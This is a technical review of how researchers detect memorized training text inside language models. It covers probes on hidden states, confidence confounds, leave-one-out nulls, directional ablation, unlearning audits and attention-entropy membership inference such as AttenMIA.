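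Experiments on factual recall provide some independent evidence. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on questions the models could answer from memory, pairing each question with a context that contained a false answer. For example, the context might say that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. The researchers averaged the models' hidden states over relevant contexts and over irrelevant ones, and took the difference. Adding this vector to a model's hidden states pushed the model towards recalling the true answer, and subtracting it pushed the model towards copying the false one.

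Recall needed a push ten times as strong as copying did. The push towards recall also worked only when applied to the tokens of the false answer, whereas the push towards copying worked at several places in the prompt. This fits Slonski's observation that repetition tends to win. But on one question set, the strongest push towards recall restored the true answer in up to 66% of cases in Gemma2-2B, while the push towards copying produced the false one in up to 34%. The experiments involve short answers, whereas reciting a speech requires the model to choose the stored word dozens of times in a row, and the balance between recall and copying could shift along the way.

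### Errors and a probe trained on loss

Slonski examined 1,000 sequences that the probe classified as memorized although their average loss was above 2. In 79.2% of them, a few badly predicted tokens had raised the average. Most of these sequences were templates that many websites share, with only a name or a few specifications changed. For example, if nine tokens of a notice have a loss of 0.1 each and a three-token company name has a loss of 9 per token, the average is 2.3, even though the model has memorized everything except the name. Slonski counts such sequences as correctly classified.

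Calls to action such as "Click here to" made up 10.6%, and disclaimers such as "By clicking next, you agree that we" made up another 7.4%. Slonski considers these real errors and suspects that they occur because the sequences are so similar in structure. The remaining 2.8% had no clear explanation. In every case, the neurons from the original search had also classified the sequence as memorized. The probe had learned the mistake from their labels, and a test against those labels would have counted its answer as correct.

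The percentages cover only sequences with high loss. They exclude stock phrases that the model predicts well, so the probe's overall error rate remains unknown. Slonski also looked for missed cases among sequences with a loss below 1 that neither the memorization probe nor the repetition probe had flagged. All of them involved memorization, repetition or "another known complementary mechanism", and this last category is broad enough to include many misses.

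To reduce the false alarms, Slonski trained another probe to predict a graded label instead of a yes or no. Non-memorized tokens kept the label 0. For memorized tokens, the label depended on the loss:

label = (1 − min(loss, 2) / 2)²

A loss of 0 gives a label of 1, a loss of 0.2 gives 0.81, a loss of 1 gives 0.25, and a loss of 2 or more gives 0. The average score of the misclassified tokens fell from 0.91 to 0.27, while the average for correctly recognised memorized tokens fell only from 0.94 to 0.82.

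The graded probe can also separate complete from partial memorization. In a fully memorized sentence, the model may give the word "provide" a probability of nearly 100%, while in a slightly memorized one it may give "provide" 80% and "supply" 10%, with similar splits at most other words. But the new labels tie the probe more closely to the model's confidence, which makes it harder to measure what the hidden activations are supposed to add beyond that confidence. It is also unclear whether the "misclassified" tokens include the templates, which Slonski regards as memorized. If they do, part of the improvement comes from giving memorized text lower scores.

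### The certainty activation

Activation 1668, one number in the hidden state, ranked at the top for Cohen's d in every layer. It takes unusually large values from layer 4 onwards, and it falls when the model is confident about the next token. In layer 13, its correlation with the probability of the most likely token was about −0.7, so a linear relationship would account for roughly half of the variation.

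Activation 1668 drops on memorized text, but also on repetition, recalled facts and the completion of words. It would probably also drop on the last "herons" in the invented counting story. So the hidden-state activation that best separated memorized speeches from their controls is, as far as Slonski could tell, a general measure of confidence. This results directly from choosing memorized samples by confidence without matching the controls in the same way. Any probe that takes the whole hidden state as input can use this activation.

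Slonski knew of the problem and chose neuron 1857 because it seemed more specific to memorization, but the study doesn't report how often that neuron responds to confident text that isn't memorized. Readers could judge the method better from separate figures for repetitions, recalled facts and number patterns than from the 99.9% figure.

It is unclear why the model has such an activation. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied numbers in the last layer's hidden state that take extreme values on most inputs. In Pythia-12B, 36 of these numbers make the model more likely to predict common words such as "the". When the researchers set every other number to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens over 50,000 texts. Activation 1668 could work similarly. A high value would favour common words when there is little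 other information about the next token, and a low value would allow a more specific prediction. But Macocco and colleagues didn't examine Pythia 1B, and most of the outliers they found in the last layer were not outliers in earlier layers.

Other work connects confidence with the choice between memory and the prompt. *Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities, and some neurons seem to regulate it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that keeping one such neuron's activation low in GPT-2 Small cut entropy by up to 70% on repeated 200-token sequences, so the neuron normally makes the model less confident when it repeats text. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that such neurons also inhibit copying from the prompt in models of up to 8 billion parameters. If the same neurons influence both confidence and the source of a prediction,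 a detector can't easily separate confidence from source by ignoring a few activations.

### Larger models and other meanings of memorization

Researchers have since trained probes on larger models, but many of them use "memorization" in a different sense. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, among them Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They compared questions that call for reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", with questions that call for memory, such as "What is the capital city of the USA?". At each layer, they took the hidden state of the question's last token and computed a difference in means:

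r = average h over reasoning questions − average h over memory questions

A new question's position along r then indicates which group it resembles. GPT-4o scored each question in MMLU-Pro, a large collection of exam questions, from 0 for pure memory to 1 for pure reasoning. The rank correlation between position and score was 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which require both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

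Hong and colleagues define memorization as poor generalization in reasoning, where a model solves a familiar problem but fails on a modified version. In practice, most of their labels reflect whether a question seems to require recalled knowledge. Neither criterion involves fixed wording. A model can recall the capital of the USA without reproducing any training document, and Hong and colleagues didn't test whether the direction responds when a model recites a licence. High accuracy on their task is therefore no evidence that a probe can detect recitation.

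They also shifted hidden states along r while the models answered. Shifting towards reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro from 29.2% to 44.7%, but raised Mistral 7B's by only 0.9 points. In another test, they selected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose position along r contradicted the GPT-4o score. After the shift, the model answered 21% of them correctly. Any change to the answers would be expected to produce part of that gain, because accuracy on these questions started at zero.

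One of their experiments is more closely related to training data. GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers in problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of school math problems. Shifting the models away from reasoning hurt their performance more on the changed problems than on the originals. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly relied on memory. This is plausible, but they didn't check the training data.

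A direction that separates two sets of questions may also depend mainly on their vocabulary. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested this on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction separated them with an AUC of 1.00, as good as a probe that used all 1,024 numbers in the hidden state. But a classifier based only on which words occurred in each question reached 0.99. Nabi calls the task factual recall and avoids the word "memorization".

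Nabi then compared the model with a publicly released version trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics. A newly computed direction still separated the two groups perfectly, but it was about 63 degrees away from the original direction on average (a cosine of 0.45). The old direction might still work, since very different directions can separate groups that lie far apart, but anyone who builds a detector on a base model should test it again after every round of further training.

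*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the vocabulary problem by comparing prompts that contain the same sentences in a different order. The researchers trained GPT-2 and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on puzzles in which the answer for a given name was always the same colour, such as red for Vicky. In a new puzzle, the clues could imply that Vicky was crimson, so answering "red" indicated memory and "crimson" indicated reasoning from the clues. The researchers then looked for pairs of reordered prompts where the model gave the memorized answer to one and the reasoned answer to the other.

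Both prompts contain the same words, so a classifier can't succeed by recognising the topic. Classifiers trained on the hidden states were considerably more accurate in deeper layers, which suggests that the hidden states carry information about where the answer comes from. Changing the relevant neurons switched GPT-2 from the memorized to the reasoned answer in 83.7% of cases, but in the opposite direction in only 35.8%. As in the experiments on copying, it was easier to make the model use the prompt than its memory. However, the memorized item here is a single wrong word that the researchers deliberately trained into the model. It is not known whether the same neurons would be active while a model recites a paragraph.

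Probes for membership in the training data have produced much weaker results. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes an earlier activation probe that reached an AUC of 69.8% on Pythia 2.8B and 60.3% on OpenLLaMA 13B. In both tests the members were older than the non-members, so differences in topic may account for part of these scores. On models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, with members and non-members from the same source, the AUC was 54.0% after one exposure and 51.9% after two. Models can't recite most members, so these low scores don't rule out a good detector of recitation. Rupa and Andy's probes, which target memorized wording, worked on models as large as Mistral 7B.

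A probe trained on Pythia 1B won't work unchanged on another model, because activation 1668 or neuron 1857 has no counterpart there with the same number and function. Slonski expects the principle to carry over, with adjustments to the probes. Chen, Han and Miyao disabled attention heads one at a time in 20 models from six families and measured how far the output departed from the memorized text. The important heads were distributed across layers similarly in models of the same family, but differently between families. If MLP neurons follow the same pattern, the best layer for a probe in Pythia 1B would be a reasonable first guess for a larger Pythia model, but a poor one for OLMo or Llama.

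## Testing whether a probe reads memorization or only the text

Suppose researchers train a probe to distinguish the MIT licence from a single paraphrase of it. To get enough examples, they put different neutral openings, such as "Here is a passage:", before each text. The probe will classify new examples with 100% accuracy, even if the model has memorized neither text, because it only has to recognise which of the two follows the opening. Rupa and Andy found that probes built on a single memorized sequence always reach 100%, so a perfect score can't show whether the model has memorized anything.

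Using more passages doesn't help if the two groups of text differ in other ways. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested membership inference datasets with classifiers that never query the language model. One classifier only looks for dates, and another only counts words. *Leak It* (2026) repeated these tests on WikiMIA, where the members are older than the non-members, and the word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.970. On MIMIR, where both groups come from the same distribution, it still reached 0.646.

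Any probe should at least beat a classifier that uses only word counts. Beating it isn't sufficient evidence of memorization, because hidden states also represent grammar, topic and style, which word counts mostly miss.

### Leaving one passage out

Rupa and Andy address this by testing the probe on a passage left out of its training. They collected several texts that a model predicts well, such as the beginnings of the MIT, Apache and GPL licences, a Creative Commons notice and the "Lorem ipsum" filler text, and paired each with a paraphrased control. They put each of 24 neutral openings before every text and recorded the hidden state of the last token at every layer.

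For each layer, they then held out one memorized passage and its control, trained a linear probe on the remaining pairs, and used it to classify the held-out pair. They repeated this for every pair and averaged the accuracies. A probe trained on the Apache and GPL licences can't recognise the MIT licence by its exact wording, so it has to rely on something that the memorized passages share and the controls lack.

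That shared property might not be memorization, so Rupa and Andy compared the accuracy with two baselines, or nulls. For the first, they shuffled the labels in the training data. A sound procedure should then score about 50%. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced the idea of testing probes on arbitrary labels, and argues that a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe can learn as well as on what the hidden states contain. Shuffling can expose a mistake in the procedure, such as a held-out passage that leaks into the training data, but it can't show whether the probe relies on differences in wording, because it breaks the link between the labels and the wording too.

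The second null addresses wording. Each passage has a second paraphrase, which the model hasn't memorized either. For the MIT licence, one paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied" and the other "Authorization is hereby withheld". A leave-one-out probe that learns to tell the first paraphrases from the second ones shows how far differences in wording alone carry over to a new passage. The memorization gap at a layer is the difference between the two accuracies:

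gap = accuracy on memorized passages and paraphrases − accuracy on two sets of paraphrases

If the first accuracy is 0.95 and the second is 0.70, the gap is 0.25. The first accuracy is 45 percentage points above chance, but a probe can gain 20 of those points on texts the model never memorized.

### The measured gaps

Rupa and Andy found positive average gaps in all three models:

| Model | Memorized passages | Mean gap over layers | Largest gap |
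|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | +0.347 | +0.537 (layer 6 of 6) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | +0.191 | +0.449 (layer 21 of 24) |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | +0.297 | +0.471 (layer 11 of 32) |

In the last layer of Pythia-70M, the probe classified 99.2% of the held-out examples correctly, compared with 45.5% for the two sets of paraphrases. The gap didn't grow or shrink steadily with model size. On a fixed set of seven passages, the mean gap was between +0.274 and +0.334 in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

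The pools are very small, and at least half of the passages in the Pythia-70M and GPT-2 pools are licences. A single passage can change the results considerably. Leaving the opening line of a Python script out of the Pythia-70M pool, which reduces it to seven passages, lowers the gap in the last layer from +0.537 to +0.241. The largest gap is then +0.643, at layer 4. In GPT-2 Medium, leaving out one passage at a time gave mean gaps between +0.095 and +0.250. The gap stayed positive, but its lowest value is half the original figure. Rupa and Andy also repeated the training with five random seeds, which changed the gap by less than 0.001, but that only shows that fitting the probe is nearly deterministic.

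Rupa and Andy ran a larger test on 30 passages from the Pile, to be sure Pythia had trained on them. They sampled 4,000 documents and measured how often the model's top choice for the next token was correct. They used the 30 best-predicted documents as the memorized group and poorly predicted documents from the same parts of the Pile as controls. The gap peaked at +0.413 at layer 3 and stayed between +0.362 and +0.459 whichever passage they held out. Because these controls are real documents, the probe can't succeed by recognising texts that researchers wrote. But 28 of the 30 memorized documents come from GitHub, so the larger pool adds little variety.

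In all of these tests, the groups still also differ in the model's confidence. In the Pythia-70M pools, a passage could count as memorized only if its average log-probability per token was above −2, a typical probability of about 14%. In the seven-passage pool, the controls had to fall below −3, or about 5%. In the Pile test, the model's top choice was correct for 98.0% of the tokens in the memorized documents and 35.3% of those in the controls.

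A probe that responds to the model's confidence would generalise very well to a held-out passage. Neither null would reveal this, because shuffling the labels makes confidence useless to the probe, and the model predicts both sets of paraphrases poorly. Slonski's "certainty activation" shows that a hidden state can contain a confidence signal. The leave-one-out test therefore shows that a probe does more than recognise particular passages, but not whether it detects memorization or confidence.

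### What an untrained network can do

Rupa and Andy also ran the test on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, which can't have memorized anything. Its mean gap was +0.188, compared with +0.323 for the trained model on the same seven passages. Nearly three-fifths of the average gap appears without training, so subtracting the accuracy on the two sets of paraphrases doesn't remove all the effects of wording.

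Other researchers have seen similar results with different tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that probes on randomly initialised models perform surprisingly well. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), such probes did clearly better than guessing the most common answer, but far worse than probes on trained models. The study attributes their success mostly to word identity, since even a random network starts by giving each word its own vector.

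Word choice alone could produce a gap here, because both paraphrases of a licence may use words of refusal. If real licences tend to contain "granted" and the paraphrases contain "denied" or "withheld", then telling a licence from a paraphrase is easier than telling two paraphrases apart. The second null would then underestimate how much a probe can achieve from wording.

In the random network, the gap peaks at +0.327 at layer 1 and falls to −0.042 at layer 6. In the trained network, it reaches +0.643 at layer 4 and is still +0.241 at layer 6. Rupa and Andy conclude that pretraining produces the gap in the deep layers, and they base their claims on those layers.

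That conclusion is reasonable, but pretraining also teaches a model about grammar, style and meaning. Braun took texts that postdate the training data of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, split them into two groups with different surface features, and trained probes to tell the groups apart. Accuracy rose steeply towards the middle layers and then fell, varying by 12.6 to 29.1 percentage points across layers. Neither group was in the training data, so differences in the text alone can produce a peak in the middle layers of a trained model.

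To test whether the GPT-2 Medium probe simply detects legal language, Rupa and Andy also applied it to 19 legal passages that the model hadn't memorized. At layer 21, the probe classified only 14.9% of them as memorized, compared with 93.9% at the embedding layer, before any attention or MLP step. The layer-21 probe therefore doesn't just respond to legal language, which is the strongest evidence in its favour.

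The other control used 12 memorized and control continuations for Pythia-70M that shared a prefix and had similar vocabulary. Accuracy fell to between 0.590 and 0.727, depending on the layer. This is weak evidence for a signal beyond vocabulary, because random guessing on 12 cases would get at least eight right about one time in five.

A more decisive control would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the passages. The pairs that Wei and colleagues trained with and without planted text would allow this. If the gap appeared only in the model trained on the passages, their wording could hardly explain it, although the model's confidence still might.

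Braun ran a related test within one 1.4-billion-parameter model. Its developers had inserted a random subset of questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, into its training data, either 7 or 50 times. A text-only classifier separated the inserted questions from the withheld ones with only 50.8 to 51.5% accuracy, so the wording was almost no help in telling them apart.

Braun found no reliable signal with probes either. One of four comparisons had a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the baseline. That comparison also involved the questions with 7 copies, although one would expect a signal in those with 50 instead. Braun's statistic measures how accuracy changes across layers, so it would miss a signal that is equally strong in every layer. The test also concerns whether the questions were in the training data, not whether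 the model is reciting them.

### Removing the probe's direction

Even a probe that detects memorization perfectly may rely on information that the model doesn't use for recitation. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing for this by removing the information that the probe uses and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In experiments on the language model BERT, a probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on that property.

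Rupa and Andy applied this idea to Pythia-70M. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. If ŵ is that direction, scaled to length one, the following step removes a hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

For example, if h is (3, 4) and ŵ is (1, 0), removing the component along ŵ leaves (0, 4). The probe then gives every hidden state the same score, because no hidden state has any component left along ŵ, the direction the probe uses.

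The researchers removed the direction at layer 4, where the gap was largest, and then trained new probes. The gap at that layer fell from +0.643 to +0.161, and the mean gap over all layers fell from +0.323 to +0.193. The gap partly recovered by layer 6, apparently because the later layers reconstructed some of the signal from what remained in the hidden states.

The model continued to recite the passages, although their log-probability fell by 0.053 to 0.116 nats per token, depending on the passage. A fall of 0.116 nats would reduce a token's probability from 50% to about 45%. The effect on ordinary text was smaller, at 0.025 nats, so the direction is at least somewhat related to recall. Small losses add up when a model samples its output, so a loss of 0.116 nats per token makes a 50-token passage about 330 times less likely. But a model that always chooses the most likely token will still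 recite the passage as long as each memorized token remains the most likely.

This result supports the view that a sign of memorization that a probe can detect need not be its cause. A detector can still use the sign if it reliably accompanies recitation, but removing it won't necessarily stop the recitation. In Zhang and colleagues' work on excess likelihood, the probe separated memorized from other sequences with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.93 in two small models, and its direction hardly changed between samples of the training data. They also warn that this stability doesn't establish a causal role. The relevant evidence that an intervention reduces recitation is what the model writes afterwards.

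A small effect on behaviour may also mean that the intervention removed too little. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) raised this possibility after it removed features from language models and their performance on a reasoning task barely changed. The models may have stored the same information redundantly. In Pythia-70M, a gap of +0.161 remained at layer 4 and the signal partly returned later, so the model may have used other copies of it. The experiment shows only that recitation doesn't depend on this one direction at this one layer, and recitation may still depend on the rest of the signal.

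### When a reading below chance still carries information

A probe that labels every memorized passage as a control and every control as memorized has an accuracy of 0%, but reversing its labels gives 100%. An accuracy of 0% can therefore be as informative as 100%, while a two-way classifier with 50% accuracy provides no information. So Rupa and Andy also report the **sign-corrected accuracy**, which is the larger of a and 1 − a, where a is the raw accuracy. For example, a raw accuracy of 0.107 becomes 0.893.

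The correction changed the researchers' assessment of **probe-geometry alignment**, their method for erasing the signal. A hidden state's position along the probe's direction is a single number, h · ŵ. The method trains the model to make this number for memorized passages match the number for their controls, while another part of the training objective preserves performance on other text. The researchers refit the probe regularly during training because its direction shifts as the model changes.

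In the May 2026 version of their paper, Rupa and Andy treated probe accuracies far below 0.5 as successful erasure. A later version reports both raw and corrected accuracies. After alignment, the raw accuracy was 0.107 in the last layer of Pythia-70M and 0.061 at layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, so flipping the probe's predictions gives corrected accuracies of 0.893 and 0.939. An auditor who saw only the raw figures for these two models would have wrongly certified that the signal was gone. In Mistral-7B, two of the aligned layers had a corrected accuracy of only 0.583, but another layer that the method hadn't targeted still reached 0.881.

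The corrected figures also need caution, because the correction makes random errors look like success. A probe that guesses at random has an average corrected accuracy of 0.656 with seven passages and 0.572 with 30. Rupa and Andy therefore use raw accuracies to calculate the gaps for their small pools.

Leave-one-out testing can also produce results below chance when the passages share no signal. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a paper on brain imaging, describes a simple case. With ten examples of each class, leaving one out makes the other class more common in the training data, so a classifier that always chooses the more common class is wrong every time.

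Rupa and Andy avoid that problem by leaving out a passage together with its control, but alignment could create a similar one. Suppose that after training, three memorized passages differ from their controls by +2, −1 and −1 along some direction, so the average difference is zero. If the first pair is left out, a probe trained on the other two associates memorized text with lower values and misclassifies the first. If either of the other pairs is left out, the remaining average is +0.5, and the probe is wrong again. Its accuracy is 0%, and reversing its answers gives 100%, but only because the three differences cancel out. The reversed probe might be useless on a fourth passage. To check, an auditor would have to choose the sign using some passages and test the probe on others that weren't part of the alignment.

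### Probe readings after unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model forget particular material. Developers usually judge it by the model's output, but a probe could in principle show whether the material is still present internally. Rupa and Andy tested four published methods on Pythia-70M. Two greatly reduced the probability of the memorized passages but damaged the model's ability to predict other text. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the passages less likely, lowered their log-probability by 62 nats and almost destroyed that ability. Negative preference optimization lowered the log-probability by 19 nats and did less damage. After each of these two methods, the corrected probe accuracy in the last layer was 0.929, the same as before unlearning.

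The 0.929 figure means 13 correct answers out of 14, from seven passages and seven controls. When the researchers shuffled the labels and took the best layer's score each time, the 95th percentile of those best scores was also 0.929. A layer chosen in advance would reach this value by chance less often, but the pool is too small for such scores to establish that a memorized trace survived.

The evidence is clearer in a small transformer that the researchers trained to memorize nine short strings. This test has the kind of control that the tests on Pythia lack, a second network that never memorized the strings. The researchers trained the first network to imitate the second's predictions, and its probability of recall fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, close to that of the second network. A probe still reached 0.922 on the first network after this training, compared with at most 0.661 on the second.

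In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a more powerful kind of probe on LLaMA2-7B. They applied five unlearning methods to make the model forget a collection of news articles. They then trained a new output layer on the hidden states of each layer, using 80% of the material, and tested the text it generated on the rest. Three of the methods had reduced verbatim overlap with the articles from 56.3 to 0.3 or less, on a scale from 0 to 100, but the new output layers still recovered substantial verbatim text from several layers. Some of that overlap may be ordinary news wording, which the same procedure could also produce from a model that never saw the articles.

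In a separate test on biology questions, Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered considerable information that linear probing had suggested was absent from the model. A low score from a linear probe therefore does not prove that the information is gone.

Results on planted secrets may not apply to text that a model memorized during pretraining. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it predicted an inserted secret almost perfectly, and applied a probe trained on the naturally memorized passages. The probe scored 0.500 at every layer except layer 1, where it scored 0.521.

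This is some evidence that the probe doesn't only measure confidence, since the model predicted the secret with near certainty. But the probe uses the hidden state of the last token, which mainly reflects the model's prediction of what comes next. The model may have no confident prediction after the end of a secret, whereas a licence excerpt usually has a familiar continuation. Testing the probe partway through the secret would help separate these explanations.

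## Attention concentration and entropy

When a model recites the MIT licence, it uses attention to combine "hereby" with the earlier words "Permission is", because "hereby" alone isn't enough to predict the next word. Repeated training on a passage may teach the attention heads which earlier words matter for it. The heads would then put most of their weight on a few positions in a familiar passage and spread it more widely in new text.

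*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) starts from this hypothesis and adds that attention to familiar text should be more consistent from layer to layer. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) describes a possible mechanism. An attention head outputs a weighted average of *value vectors*, one for each position. If one weight is close to 1, the average nearly equals that position's vector, so the head can pass on one specific item instead of a blend.

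### Measuring concentration

For each token, a head has a row of T weights, a₁ to a_T, which sum to one. The simplest measure of concentration is the largest weight in the row. **Attention entropy** takes all the weights into account:

H = −Σ a_j log a_j

It is zero when one position gets all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, log T, when every position gets 1/T. Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform, which compares the row with perfectly even weights. Because the weights sum to one, it is just the distance between the entropy and its maximum:

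D = Σ a_j log( a_j / (1/T) ) = Σ a_j log a_j + log T = log T − H

Suppose a head gives one of eight positions a weight of 0.65 and the other seven 0.05 each. The large weight contributes 0.65 × ln(1/0.65), or 0.28, to the entropy, and the seven small ones contribute 1.05 together, for a total of about 1.33 nats. Equal weights would give ln 8, or 2.08, so the divergence from equal weights is about 0.75. If the head instead put 0.65 on one position and 0.35 on another, the largest weight would be the same but the entropy would fall to 0.65.

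Both entropy and divergence depend on the length of the text. Attention spread evenly over 32 positions has an entropy of 3.47 nats, compared with 4.85 over 128, so a longer text can have higher entropy than a shorter one that is equally familiar. Entropy also tends to rise during generation, since each new token has one more position to attend to than the last.

Zaree and colleagues' version of the divergence also compares every row with even weights over the whole text, although the tenth token can attend only to the first ten positions. A model that spread its attention as evenly as possible would still score about 0.92 nats on a 32-token text and 0.97 on a 128-token text. This offset cancels out when comparing texts of equal length, but it makes the absolute values hard to interpret.

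### How AttenMIA works

AttenMIA is a membership inference method for models whose internals are accessible. To motivate it, Zaree and colleagues computed the average divergence in each layer of OPT-6.7B on WikiMIA. Members had higher values than non-members in every layer, but the difference was small in some. For both groups, attention was nearly even in the early layers and became more concentrated in the deeper ones.

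The divergence from uniform is not among the features they list for the final classifier. That classifier instead uses two groups of features, and the published results keep them separate. **Transitional features** compare a head's attention map A with the map of the head that has the same number in the next layer:

- the correlation between the entries of the two maps;
- the Frobenius distance between them, which is the square root of the summed squared differences, divided by T²;
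- the average divergence between corresponding rows;
- the mean and the variance of the shift in each row's centre.

A row's centre is its attention-weighted average position, c = Σ j·a_j. If a token puts half of its weight on position 2 and half on position 6, the centre is 4. If the matching head in the next layer puts all its weight on position 5, the centre there is 5, so the shift is 1.

Pairing heads by number is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in a layer, together with their weights, would change these features but not the model's output. The features can still be informative because the numbering stays fixed within one model, but they are a poor test of the idea that attention to familiar text is consistent across layers.

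**Perturbation features** measure how the maps change when the text changes. Zaree and colleagues delete tokens at fixed positions, replace some tokens with unrelated ones, or put an unrelated non-member text in front. For each head they then compute

shift = (1/T) Σ_i KL(A_i ‖ A′_i)

where A_i is the row for token *i* in the original text and A′_i is the row after the change. The reasoning is that a damaged member no longer matches what the model saw in training, while a damaged non-member was never familiar in the first place.

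In OPT-6.7B, deleting seven tokens changed the concentration of attention more for members than for non-members. But the same paper later explains the features by saying that attention is more stable for members when the text changes, which contradicts this result. The classifier can learn either direction for each head, so high accuracy provides little support for any particular explanation of why the attention maps differ.

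Zaree and colleagues train a small neural network as the classifier, using five-fold cross-validation on labelled members and non-members from each dataset. For Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, the classifier takes almost 5,000 transitional features per text. Most of the methods they compare it with, such as loss, have no trained classifier and therefore can't learn the peculiarities of a dataset.

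### What AttenMIA detects

AttenMIA's best-known result comes from 32-token WikiMIA texts and Llama-2-13B (labeled LLaMA-13B in the results table). Its perturbation features reached an AUC of 0.996 and caught 87.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The strongest competing method, ReCaLL, which measures how a non-member prefix changes the text's likelihood, reached 0.922 and 13.3%. With 128-token texts, AttenMIA's figures fell to 0.971 and 61.0%. For Pythia 6.9B at that length, the perturbation features caught only 17.5% of members, compared with 33.3% for ReCaLL.

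These scores say little about memorization, since word counts alone already separate the two groups in WikiMIA very well. MIMIR, where both groups come from the same distribution, is a harder test. For Pythia 2.8B the results were:

| MIMIR subset | AUC, perplexity | AUC, transitional | AUC, perturbation | Members caught at 1% false positives, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM Mathematics | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 98.8% |
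| GitHub | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 95.6% |
| PubMed Central | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 67.3% |
| arXiv | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 50.9% |
| Wikipedia | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 20.0% |
| HackerNews | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 13.0% |
| Pile CC (web pages) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 7.4% |

Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, uses only the model's output. On Wikipedia and HackerNews, the transitional features did about as well as perplexity. The perturbation features did better everywhere, but on ordinary web pages they missed more than nine in ten members. Their near-perfect scores were on code and mathematics, where even perplexity did well.

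AttenMIA detects whether a text was in the training data, not whether the model is currently reciting it. It gives a single score to a complete, existing text. A training text should score high even if the model could never recite it. The perturbation features also need several extra passes over altered copies of the text, which would be awkward during generation.

One of Zaree and colleagues' tests suggests that their signal has little to do with recitation. They repeated the GitHub and HackerNews tests on Pythia models trained on a deduplicated Pile, and the AUC changed by no more than 0.02. Models recite heavily duplicated passages far more often than rare ones, so a detector of recitable text should have had a lower AUC on these models. Zaree and colleagues conclude that deduplication is too weak a defence against membership inference, which is compatible with this interpretation.

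### Other causes of concentrated attention

In many heads, the first token of a text takes a large share of the attention whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a token an **attention sink**. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) shows this in Llama 3.1 8B with the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In some models, a delimiter such as a full stop can also be a sink. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites early work on BERT in which most heads focused mainly on special tokens and punctuation. Line breaks can have a similar effect, which explains the vertical bars that Dentan and colleagues saw in their attention maps.

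An attention sink usually has a very small value vector, so the attention it receives has little effect on the head's output. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. Low entropy can therefore mean either that a head is retrieving something specific or that its output is close to zero.

Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a single head on a task in which both cases occur. Most characters followed fixed probabilities that depended only on the previous character. After a few trigger characters, such as "t" and "e", the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. At a trigger, the trained head concentrated on the preceding position. Everywhere else it concentrated on the first token and contributed little. Attention was sharp in both cases, and neither involved a memorized passage.

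A head can also switch between active and dormant depending on the type of text. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B is active on GitHub code but dormant on Wikipedia, where its attention goes to the sink. If a detector's positive examples are mostly code and its controls mostly prose, this head alone would partly separate them. This is a realistic risk because three-quarters of the recitable sequences that Chen, Han and Miyao found for Pythia 1B were code or similarly structured text.

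One remedy is to leave out the sink and rescale the remaining weights before computing the entropy. For example, if a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first of eight tokens and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy is only 0.52 nats. Without the first token, the entropy rises to ln 7, or about 1.95 nats, which is the maximum for seven positions. The head seemed highly concentrated only because of the sink, and its attention to the rest of the text is uniform.

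This correction works only if one knows where all the sinks are. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) warns that punctuation can act as a local sink, and that other tokens with little meaning may too. Some newer models have a built-in parameter that absorbs unneeded attention, but in DeepSeek-V4 the first token still receives a substantial share. A threshold from an older model may therefore not suit a newer one. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) measures value vectors and each head's output as well as attention weights.

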